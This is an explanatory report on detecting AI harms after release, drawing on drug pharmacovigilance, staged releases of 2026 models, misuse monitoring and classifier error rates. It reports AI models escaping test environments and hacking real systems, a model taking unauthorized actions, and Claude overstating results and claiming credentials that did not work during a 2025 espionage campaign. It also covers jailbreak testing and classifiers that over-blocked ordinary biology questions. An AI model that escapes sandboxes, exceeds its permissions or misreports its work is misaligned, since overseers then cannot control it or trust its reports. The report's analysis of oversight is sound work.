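Regulators can calculate the PRR without knowing how many people took the drug. If doctors report one case in twenty for every drug and every reaction, the missing reports do not affect the ratio. In practice, reporting rates vary. News coverage of a suspected reaction prompts more reports of it, which raises the PRR even though the risk has not changed. Many reports of a different reaction to the same drug can lower the PRR and hide a danger. If the new drug also drew 9,000 reports of headache, its 30 liver failures would make up only 0.3% of its 10,000 reports, and the PRR would fall to 0.6.

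### From signal to action

A signal does not show that the drug caused the harm, so assessors write a case definition, a list of the clinical features that a true case should have, and compare the reports with it. They also consider the timing and other explanations, such as hepatitis or alcohol in a case of liver failure. Ball and Dal Pan explain that this step still relies on expert judgement, and that nobody has described the reasoning in enough detail to program it. The FDA's automated tools did better at the simpler task of setting aside reports with too little information to judge. Those tools are from 2022 or earlier, and current models could probably do more of this work.

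If the assessors believe the signal, the regulator has several possible responses, which Onakpoya and colleagues list in a 2015 paper. It can add the reaction to the label, warn doctors against giving the drug to certain patients, or make the manufacturer write to doctors. In the United States it can require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. The last option is to suspend or revoke the licence, though manufacturers sometimes withdraw a drug before a regulator forces them to. There are no well-established criteria for when a drug should be withdrawn. After patients taking the diabetes drug troglitazone died from liver damage, it was withdrawn in Britain, while the American authorities at first only changed the label to require more liver tests.

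Spontaneous reports cannot give the rate of a harm, because they include only some of the injured patients and none of the unharmed ones. Regulators can estimate the rate through active surveillance, in which they search for cases themselves. The FDA does this with Sentinel, a system Congress ordered in 2007 that uses insurers' and health systems' records of many millions of patients. The FDA sends these partners a query, each partner runs it on its own records, and they return only summary results. For example, the results might show 40 liver failures among 200,000 people who took a new drug and 10 among 200,000 similar people who took an older one, a difference of about 15 cases per 100,000 users.

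A system like this works best when someone already suspects a particular injury, and the injury has to appear in ordinary medical records. Ball and Dal Pan note that nobody has yet fully assessed how such data fit into drug safety work, and they expect individual reports to remain the early warning for rare events.

### Approval with conditions

Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the example of tumour growth, which researchers can measure long before they know whether patients live longer. As a condition of approval, the company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or never takes place.

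*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers the 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Of the 52 approvals, 33 became regular approvals and 11 ended in withdrawal. Only two withdrawals were for safety reasons, so most of the others presumably followed a failed trial or a company's decision to give up on the drug.

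The FDA also attaches studies to ordinary approvals. According to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, 97 of the 110 new products it approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one required study. Companies have often been slow to complete them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count showing that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments for drugs approved in 2008 after five years. If nobody enforces a study requirement, the product stays on sale and the regulator learns nothing new. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirming trial be under way before it grants an accelerated approval.

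### The record

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, it counted 123 safety events affecting 71 of the products (32%). These included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only 3 withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Harms discovered after approval thus often changed the advice to doctors but seldom ended an approval. Withdrawals were also uncommon in Canada, where *How safe are new drugs?* counts 22 among 528 drugs approved from 1990 to 2009.

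Products with accelerated approval had safety events at 2.2 times the rate of the others. Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, but those it approved just before a legal deadline had nearly twice as many. Thin evidence and rushed decisions therefore seem more plausible causes than speed alone, though a study of this kind cannot prove it. The events counted are actions by the FDA or a manufacturer, so a drug that experts watch closely may have more of them than a worse drug that nobody studies.

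Most harms from drugs are never reported to regulators. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for adverse reactions and then checked how many had reached the authorities. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and 85% in the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel off. Doctors are unlikely to overlook such a case, yet only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national monitoring programme. An Australian hospital reported about 72% of severe skin reactions, so low reporting is not inevitable.

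Doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions because they forget, lack the time or are unsure that the drug was responsible. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had found a strong link between underreporting and doctors' knowledge and attitudes.

Regulators may take years to respond to the reports they do receive. For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched regulators' records and the medical literature for drugs withdrawn since 1950, and found the date when the reaction that led to each withdrawal was first reported.

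| Interval | All 462 drugs (median years) | Drugs launched after 1960 (median years) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 | 4 |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 | 3 |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 | 10 |

The first report of harm came sooner after launch for newer drugs. This is probably partly an artefact of the list of withdrawn drugs ending in 2013, since a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within eight years. The cutoff should also have shortened the delay between report and withdrawal, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent shortening among drugs launched after 1960, and earlier reports were not associated with faster action. Their 2015 paper has a similar result for drugs that killed people. Of 81 such drugs launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, but 38 were not withdrawn in any country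 until more than two years after it.

In one respect, these figures make regulators look slower than they were, because the first report was often a single ambiguous case that researchers can pick out only because they know the drug was later withdrawn. A regulator that acted on every such case would remove many good drugs. But the medians measure the time to the first withdrawal in any country, and other countries often followed late or not at all. Of the 462 drugs, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in only one country. Even warnings differ between neighbouring countries. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* covers 53 new medicines for which at least one of four national regulators had issued a warning or reported a withdrawal. All four had done so for only 17 of them.

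### Five years and ten days

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. In November 2000 Merck's VIGOR trial, with about 8,000 arthritis patients, reported several times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Rofecoxib might have caused heart attacks, or naproxen might have prevented some, as Merck argued. VIGOR could not distinguish between these explanations because it had no placebo group. The FDA added the finding to the drug's label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial of whether it prevented bowel polyps showed that it about doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

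Nearly four years passed between the first strong evidence against rofecoxib and its withdrawal. Spontaneous reports could have done little to shorten this delay, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and nothing about an individual case shows that the drug caused it. Onakpoya and colleagues list rofecoxib among the few drugs withdrawn on the basis of randomised comparisons. They also mention that Merck referred to unpublished trial data in its withdrawal statement but did not mention deaths.

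US authorities authorised the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine in late February 2021. On 13 April, they recommended pausing its use when they knew of six cases of a rare clot in the brain's veins among nearly seven million doses. They used the pause to look for more cases and to tell doctors how to recognise and treat the condition. On 23 April, with 15 confirmed cases, they lifted the pause and added a warning.

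Less than one case per million doses was enough to prompt the pause because these clots came with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that normally help clots form. This combination is so rare that six cases within two weeks of a vaccination were very unlikely to be a coincidence. European regulators had also just described the same condition after another company's vaccine. Officials knew how many doses clinics had given, and most Americans could get a different vaccine in the meantime. After the pause, the FDA did not restrict the vaccine to people with no acceptable alternative until May 2022.

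Some dangerous uses of AI would be hard to trace to a model, just as the heart attacks were hard to trace to the drug. Criminals broke into computer networks long before language models existed, and nothing about one more break-in would show that a model had helped. An attack with a new pathogen would be as conspicuous as the clots, but the worst harm would already be happening by the time anyone noticed it.

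### How far the comparison with AI holds

Carpenter and Ezell examine what FDA-style approval depends on. It works for medicines partly because molecules are easy to tell apart, and because a firm would struggle to run a large trial or sell a new drug in secret. They conclude that the conditions for approving frontier AI this way may not exist yet, but stress that this could change. Monitoring after release depends on somewhat different conditions, and AI models meet some of them better than others.

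When a drug harms someone, the victim is nearly always the person who took it, so a single medical record can contain both the exposure and the injury. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital is harmed by a model it didn't use. Its staff cannot name a suspect product, so their report would lack one of the four elements that the FDA requires. Someone would have to connect the attack with the model's usage records, which may not exist for an open-weight model. The comparison with drugs is much better for medical AI, because hospitals know which patients a system has assessed and what happened to them. Balendran and colleagues proposed adapting pharmacovigilance to AI systems in healthcare in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2024.

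A drug is also the same substance in every patient, so a regulator can add up thousands of reports about it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training or new scaffolding can alter an AI model, so it is often unclear whether two reports concern the same product. The Ada Lovelace Institute offers a partial answer by comparing AI models with high-risk medical devices, including software, more than with drugs. The FDA lets medical software onto the market with more uncertainty than it accepts for drugs, then monitors it continuously. Developers can also agree on a plan for later changes in advance, and changes within the plan need no new approval. This seems a good approach to a developer's own updates, but it does little about changes that other people make to downloaded copies.

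Drug regulators usually know what kinds of injury to look for, because doctors have studied for decades how medicines damage organs such as the liver and heart. Carpenter and Ezell say the lack of comparable indicators for catastrophic AI risks is perhaps the greatest obstacle to FDA-style regulation. They note that the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

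Drug regulators sometimes act before patients are injured. In 49 of the 462 withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, the decision was based on animal experiments. A test showing that a released model helps novices with a pathogen is similar evidence, because it reveals a danger before anyone is harmed. These withdrawals are a precedent for restricting a product on laboratory evidence, but most of the statistical methods of pharmacovigilance, including the PRR, don't help until injuries have accumulated.

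Unlike a side effect, a person planning an attack tries to escape notice, but drug regulators have also had to deal with concealment by dishonest manufacturers. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented cases in which companies disguised the reactions they reported, such as lung disease from the diet drug dexfenfluramine. Regulators have also dealt with users who want the harmful effect, or at least do not mind it. Abuse and dependence contributed to 52 of the 462 withdrawals. But a malicious user of AI may be looking for new ways to make it dangerous to others, which a person who abuses a painkiller is not doing.

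Patients also react to a drug independently. One patient's liver failure doesn't make another's more likely, so last year's rate is a fair guide to next year's. Uses of an AI model are not independent, because users share jailbreaks. Vaccines made from live viruses raise a related problem, because the virus can sometimes spread to other people, but Carpenter and Ezell note that infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs.

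Recall works fairly well for drugs, at least within one country, because pharmacies stop selling them and patients run out. It can work better for a model on its developer's servers, but it hardly works for open-weight models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, though, wants regulators to have the power to make hosting sites such as Hugging Face suspend harmful models too. Carpenter and Ezell add that a failed drug on a shelf endangers nobody, whereas an unreleased model can still be stolen.

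Defenders of the comparison between drugs and AI mostly defend only part of it. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for adverse event reporting that doesn't depend on licensing. They accept that nobody can list the risks of AI in advance, and consider this a reason to start collecting reports. Reporting would be compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for the rest, because a broad duty could overwhelm the authorities with poor reports. This seems sensible for harms that start small and recur. It offers less protection against a harm that is catastrophic the first time it occurs, unless people also report near misses, as Gailmard and colleagues intend.

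History supports starting with powers to act after release. A 1906 law let US authorities remove bad drugs from sale, but Congress did not require review before sale until 1938, after an untested medicine had killed more than 100 people. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop through similar learning, but they also see a danger in this, since the most severe harms may be hard to recover from. Capacity is another problem. The FDA has about 18,000 staff and a budget of $8 billion, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, whereas the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had $10 million for 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

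### Where AI has the advantage

Confirming a discovery should often be much easier with a model than with a drug. A doctor cannot ethically give a drug again to a patient whose liver it may have destroyed. A tester can send the same request to the same version of a model a thousand times, change one word and try again, or switch off safeguards to see which failed. Some findings will still take weeks to check, as the attack on the AES cipher did, but many can be checked in an afternoon.

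Developers who run a model on their own servers also hold central logs of its use, so they need not rely on busy outsiders to report problems. They can count the total number of requests, whereas spontaneous reports of drug harms don't show how many people took the drug. But the logs cover only traffic through those servers and don't record what users did with the answers.

The developer of such a model can also change it for every user at once, and can undo the change just as quickly if the alarm was false. Mistakenly suspending a drug can harm patients who have no other treatment. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* describes how sales of the leukaemia drug ponatinib stopped in 2013 because of life-threatening blood clots, then resumed two months later because the benefits outweighed the risk for a narrow group of patients. Where users can switch to another model for a few days, a regulator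 could reasonably order a brief suspension on weaker evidence than it would need to suspend a drug.

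## Releasing a model in stages

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can quickly change it or cut off access, and in a staged release it uses this control from the first day. If early users find something dangerous, the developer can cut off access without disrupting millions of customers. The stages differ in who gets the model, what the developer can learn and how much it can still undo.

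| Stage | Who gets access | What the developer can learn | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the AI agents working for them | How the model behaves in real work | Nearly everything, unless someone steals the model or it acts outside the company |
| Vetted partners | Chosen organisations, often with fewer safeguards | What skilled people can do with the model | Access, but not what partners have learned or built |
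| Limited preview | A small group using the version meant for the public | Whether safeguards hold, and how often they block ordinary work | The same, plus the plan for a wider release |
| General access | Anyone with an account | Unexpected uses and determined attacks | Everyone's access, but not answers already given |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | What people publish about their modified copies | Almost nothing |

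Even internal use is not fully reversible. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that over the summer models from several companies escaped internal test environments and some hacked into real systems. After general release, people can also train another model on the original's answers, which developers call distillation. Withdrawing the original does not remove models trained this way.

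The best-known early trial of staged release was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full-sized model. Each stage put a larger model on the internet permanently, so OpenAI had to judge the next model by how people had used a weaker one. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly kept the model the same and changed who could use it. All the models discussed below stayed on the companies' servers.

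### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations instead of the public. The launch partners in the programme, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. The partners searched their own code and, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

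No test before release could have shown the model's ability on so much real software. But the partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, so their work revealed very little about other risks, such as whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Their work also revealed little about safeguards. Classifiers monitored the partners' conversations for misuse but did not block anything, according to an online digest of the model's system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*.

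In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this strength to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with new classifiers, while Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions.

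Since the partners had not tested these safeguards, Anthropic relied on people it had asked to attack them. Outsiders in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would let a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. AISI, the British testing institute, made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic replied that probably nobody can rule out such jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely. It released Fable 5 the same day, but had to suspend both models three days later under a US government directive.

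Restricted access is also no longer only a step towards general release. Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations when it introduced the model, according to the version history on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. A hospital's security team and a member of the public may therefore use the same underlying model under different rules for as long as it is on sale. Machine Herald (2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, with three levels of access for cybersecurity work. The lowest level offers a public model, the middle level gives defenders looser filters, and the top level offers a special model called GPT-5.5-Cyber.

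### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June because two White House offices asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Officials were still working out the voluntary framework that the president had ordered that month. About 20 organisations got access, all with government approval, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

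OpenAI had its own reasons to be cautious about Sol, the strongest of the three models. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) places Sol below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity but acknowledges that such thresholds cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI intended the preview to show whether the safeguards limited misuse while still letting legitimate users do their work.

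The preview lasted 13 days. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives. OpenAI widened the preview to users around the world on 7 July, according to 9to5Mac, and opened the models to everyone on 9 July.

### How much a stage can detect

The number of partners matters less than how much they use the model. Suppose 500 partners each make 200 runs a day for 30 days, which gives 3 million runs. A behaviour that appears once in a million runs should appear about three times, and the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%. The rule of three used to interpret a trial can therefore also be used to plan how many runs it needs.

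The calculation assumes that someone notices every occurrence. If the partners notice and report only a tenth of them, the 3 million runs reveal no more than 300,000 fully monitored runs would. The stage then has a 95% chance of revealing a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 runs, but only a 26% chance of revealing the one-in-a-million behaviour. Even a tenth may be optimistic, since the median study of drug reactions found 94% unreported. At a billion uses a day, a behaviour slightly rarer than one in 100,000 could go undetected in this stage and then occur almost 10,000 times a day.

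One report may also be a mistake. Drug regulators usually want at least three cases before they call something a signal, and it takes about 6.3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing three. With the same 500 partners, the stage would have to last nine weeks instead of one month, even if they noticed every case.

By this standard, the GPT-5.6 preview could have been very informative or hardly informative, depending on how many runs the participating organisations made. If 20 organisations each made 200 runs a day for 13 days, they made 52,000 runs in total, enough to detect a behaviour that appears about once in 17,000 runs. To reach 3 million runs, each would have needed about 11,500 a day. A large company with many AI agents could manage that easily, but a small security firm might not.

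Internal use can produce a lot of runs too. If a company has 3,000 staff and each makes 100 runs a day, often through agents, they reach 3 million in ten days. Staff mostly do programming and research, so their use is good for catching a model that takes unauthorised actions, but it reveals little about what a fraudster would ask for. A behaviour that appears only in answers about viruses will probably never show up in 3 million runs by software engineers.

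### What a real gate needs

Each stage of a release delays wider access, but it acts as a check only if some result would stop the developer from moving on. Before a stage begins, the developer has to decide what question it should answer, how much use the model must get at a minimum, and which results would stop the release from expanding.

For a model with strong hacking skills, the developer could test whether a skilled attacker can get past the public version's safeguards and complete a simulated attack on a company network within 100 hours. Before moving to the next stage, the developer might require at least 20 independent teams to try for 100 hours each, alongside several million ordinary runs. A single confirmed success would keep the model at its current stage until the developer had repaired the safeguard and new teams had attacked it again.

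Even this demanding gate gives limited assurance. If all 20 teams fail, as many as 14% of similar teams could still succeed, at 95% confidence. Participants in the Fable 5 bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on it in total. If that was ten people working 100 hours each, the upper limit would be 26%. If hundreds of people shared those hours, the evidence would be weaker in another way, because few of them would have had time for a difficult attack.

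The developer has to fix the minimum exposure in advance, because if it can stop whenever it likes, it will eventually see a week without the behaviour and stop there. In the example with 500 partners, the one-in-a-million behaviour appears 0.7 times a week on average, so about half of all weeks pass without it. A developer that widens access after any clean week has a 50% chance of doing so in the first week and a 75% chance by the end of the second. Requiring the full 30 days reduces the chance of a false pass to 5%.

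*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a stopping rule. Whenever a model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, its developer pauses certain work, other developers pause related work, and nobody resumes until the model meets safety thresholds. Anthropic applied a similar rule to its own staff in 2026. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security exit criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

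The release stages of 2026 were less well defined. OpenAI said what it wanted to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview but named no result that would prolong it, and announced at the start that it planned general release within weeks, so the preview was closer to a scheduled step than a test the model had to pass. Government approval was a condition, since OpenAI waited for it, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* notes that it was unclear even how officials decided which customers could have access. Anthropic did set a condition in April, that safeguards must reliably prevent misuse. But "reliably" was not defined, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards met the condition, given AISI's progress towards a jailbreak.

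### Findings that changed a later stage

The clearest example of a developer holding back a release is Anthropic's decision in the autumn of 2026. In an essay published on 30 November, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches because it had found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model that seemed too risky to give them without restrictions. It delayed the model's full internal use while it continued testing and improved its monitoring, as Johnson quotes Amodei.

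This pause is separate from another decision in the same essay, to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the delay is to training. The pause on release has no set length and ends when the classifiers are good enough. That is the right sort of condition, but Amodei does not say how anyone will measure that.

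Earlier cases are similar. In August OpenAI introduced new safety practices after finding that its unreleased model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 also affected how it released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 beat specialised systems at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, though nobody had trained it for this. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it decided that this might not be enough and sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model.

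In all these cases, though, the evidence seems to have come from the developer's own work or from testers it had engaged. Evidence that the partners' discoveries changed the terms of general release is much harder to find. The thousands of flaws the Glasswing partners reported were in their own software. These flaws confirmed that Mythos Preview was dangerous in the wrong hands, which Anthropic had concluded before giving the partners access. The months of restricted access were valuable mainly because Anthropic used them to build classifiers. Public accounts of GPT-5.6's clearance mention government testing and talks, but no discovery by the 20 organisations. There may have been some, since OpenAI says it reproduces new jailbreaks, fixes them and adds them to its permanent tests. But outsiders cannot learn much from a stage unless the developer publishes how many runs it included, what users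 reported and what changed as a result.

### Objections to staging

The most obvious weakness is that vetted users are unlike attackers. A bank that wants to secure its own software has no reason to disguise its requests, and it could lose access if it misbehaves. Developers can add testers who act as attackers, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. These methods help a good deal with safeguards, but they do not reproduce a large crowd of strangers who share what works. Developers could come closer by opening a model to a few per cent of ordinary users, chosen at random, for several weeks. The worldwide preview of GPT-5.6 lasted two days, which is too short to fix much.

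Early access also gives the chosen organisations an advantage. Some of the world's largest companies got Mythos Preview while smaller competitors, and most of the people who maintain free software, had to wait. OpenAI objected to its own preview partly on these grounds, saying that such a process keeps the best tools from developers and cyber defenders and should not become the norm. The case for early access is that defenders need time to repair software before attackers get the same model, and that Glasswing's partners look after code that billions of people depend on. This is a good argument for a head start, but it supports choosing partners by what they maintain, not by their size or their relationship with the developer. It also supports admitting more partners quickly. Anthropic admitted more in June and plans to let cybersecurity organisations apply. The argument is weaker for a model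 whose main danger is biological, because defenders cannot make people resistant to a pathogen in a few weeks.

Commercial pressure may be the hardest problem. A developer earns little from a model that only 50 organisations can use, and a competitor may launch something similar at any time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic took less than three months to go from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. According to PC Gamer, it had also dropped an earlier pledge to stop developing more powerful models if safeguards were not ready.

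Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that competition can also reward caution. Job candidates, and sometimes customers, prefer a company with responsible practices, so others copy it. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. The company's shares rose about 7% after the November announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed. But one morning's trading is thin evidence, and the pause on general release had only just begun to cost the company anything. The pause does show that a developer can hold a model back under commercial pressure. It is less clear whether a developer will do so for long, because the company that would lose the revenue also decides when the classifiers are good enough.

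Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is immature. Publishing thresholds before a stage begins would reduce these disputes, but someone would still have to decide whether an unfinished jailbreak, like the one AISI was working on, counts as a failure.

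## Monitoring use and repeating the tests

Developers can't choose who uses a model once it is open to the public. If the model runs on their own servers, though, they can still monitor how people use it and test it again as methods improve. New tests can reveal what people could do with the model beyond the uses that monitoring has recorded. Misuse found through monitoring should help testers decide where to look, but developers seem to have few firm arrangements for using it this way.

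### From a conversation to a capability test

Suppose a user asks a model to look for weaknesses in a company's network. The developer logs the requests and answers, the account, the model version and any tools the model used. Classifiers, smaller automated systems that label text as harmless or potentially harmful, check the conversation as it happens. They can block an answer, pass the request to a weaker model or raise an alert.

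A single alert is weak evidence of an attack, since security staff ask for this kind of help every day. Software therefore groups each alert with others from the same account and with similar activity elsewhere. An analyst reads the resulting case and decides whether it looks like an authorised security test or an attack. If it looks like an attack, the developer closes the accounts, warns the target and may inform the police.

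Once the developer has closed an account to stop misuse, the monitoring team has done its job. But the logs also contain evidence about the model: how far it got, which tools it had and how often a person had to help. If it completed a step that it had failed in tests before release, the original estimate of its capability was too low. That matters for every user, not only the one who lost their account. The discovery can affect a licence only if someone passes it to the people who test capabilities and they have a reason to reopen the assessment.

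### Why most alerts are false

Dangerous conversations are so rare that even a very good filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 million conversations include 100 dangerous ones, and a filter catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes almost 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

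The developer can run a second check on the flagged conversations. If this check catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about 86 real alerts and 100 false ones remain. The share of real alerts rises to about 46%, and one analyst can read them all in a week. But the two checks together miss 14 or 15 dangerous conversations, up from 5 with the filter alone.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but both may flag a student's question about how a toxin affects nerve cells for the same reason. If the second check flags 10% of the filter's false alarms instead of 0.1%, about 10,000 false alarms remain, and fewer than 1% of the remaining alerts are real.

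Grouping alerts by account can help as much as a second check. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 5 million accounts with 20 conversations each, and all the dangerous ones come from five attackers. If the developer investigates only accounts with at least three flagged conversations, it will almost certainly find all five attackers, along with about six innocent users. This calculation assumes that false alarms are random, but they tend to fall on people whose work resembles an attacker's, such as virologists and security researchers.

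A developer can tolerate many more false alarms if no person has to read them. When Claude Fable 5 launched, its classifiers sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model, even requests for help understanding a lab result, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic then rewrote the rules that its classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic announced that in its tests the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

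This correction was quick, but it fixed false alarms, which users notice and complain about. Nobody complains when a classifier misses a dangerous request, so ordinary use gives a developer plenty of evidence for loosening the classifier and little for tightening it. The developer therefore has to look for misses deliberately. Anthropic did check that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm.

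### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of serious misuse that monitoring caught. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

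The individual tasks looked legitimate, but the sustained activity led to detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators traced the operation, closed accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The company published a report on the operation in November.

Ten days is much shorter than the years that drug regulators can take, but it is only part of the feedback lag. Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group worked before anyone noticed.

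Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking, extended its detection to the new attack patterns and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It also used the case in its policies on cyber harm. Nearly all of these changes are for catching misuse. The published list includes no new capability test and no revised estimate of what Claude can do, though the company may have done such work privately.

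Yet the case provided considerable evidence about capability. Anthropic had expected these abilities to develop but was struck by how quickly they did so at scale. It also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything.

Testers could use both findings to rebuild the attackers' setup on a simulated network, run the model with the same tools and count how many steps it completes without help. If it completes more steps than it did before release, the earlier estimate of its capabilities was too low. Estimates for other companies' models may also be too low, since Anthropic thinks the case probably reflects how frontier models behave in general.

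The campaign was misuse, but the safeguards also failed, and the campaign may have revealed more capability than the tests had. If a monitoring team records such a case only as misuse, it will close the accounts and improve the filters but leave the risk assessment unchanged.

### Privacy and how long to keep the logs

Analysts can investigate a case like this only if they can read conversations, and people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets. In their NIST report, Rao and colleagues list the threat to privacy as one of the barriers to monitoring.

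Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, was an early attempt to study use without people reading individual conversations. A model summarised each conversation, leaving out private details. Software grouped similar summaries, and the model gave each group a title. Clio dropped groups with too few users, so analysts saw only fairly common kinds of use. Rao and colleagues note that Clio could not establish what users intended, and that its findings might not apply to other AI systems. They also mention a later study of ChatGPT, which similarly published only aggregate results.

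The bigger problem for finding dangerous capabilities is that dropping small groups removes the rarest uses, and a new capability may first appear in a single conversation. The Good-Turing estimate also relies on these one-off cases, which a tool like Clio would hide. A developer could partly solve this by counting them without showing their content, and letting a small team open one only if a classifier has also flagged it.

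The developer also has to decide how long to keep conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic adopted a retention period of 30 days. That is long enough for a ten-day investigation, though it may not reach back to the start of a long campaign. If someone publishes a new way to draw out a dangerous capability five months after a model's release, the developer can search only the last month of conversations for earlier uses. Keeping flagged conversations for longer would help a little, but the classifiers that flagged them were not built to detect the new method.

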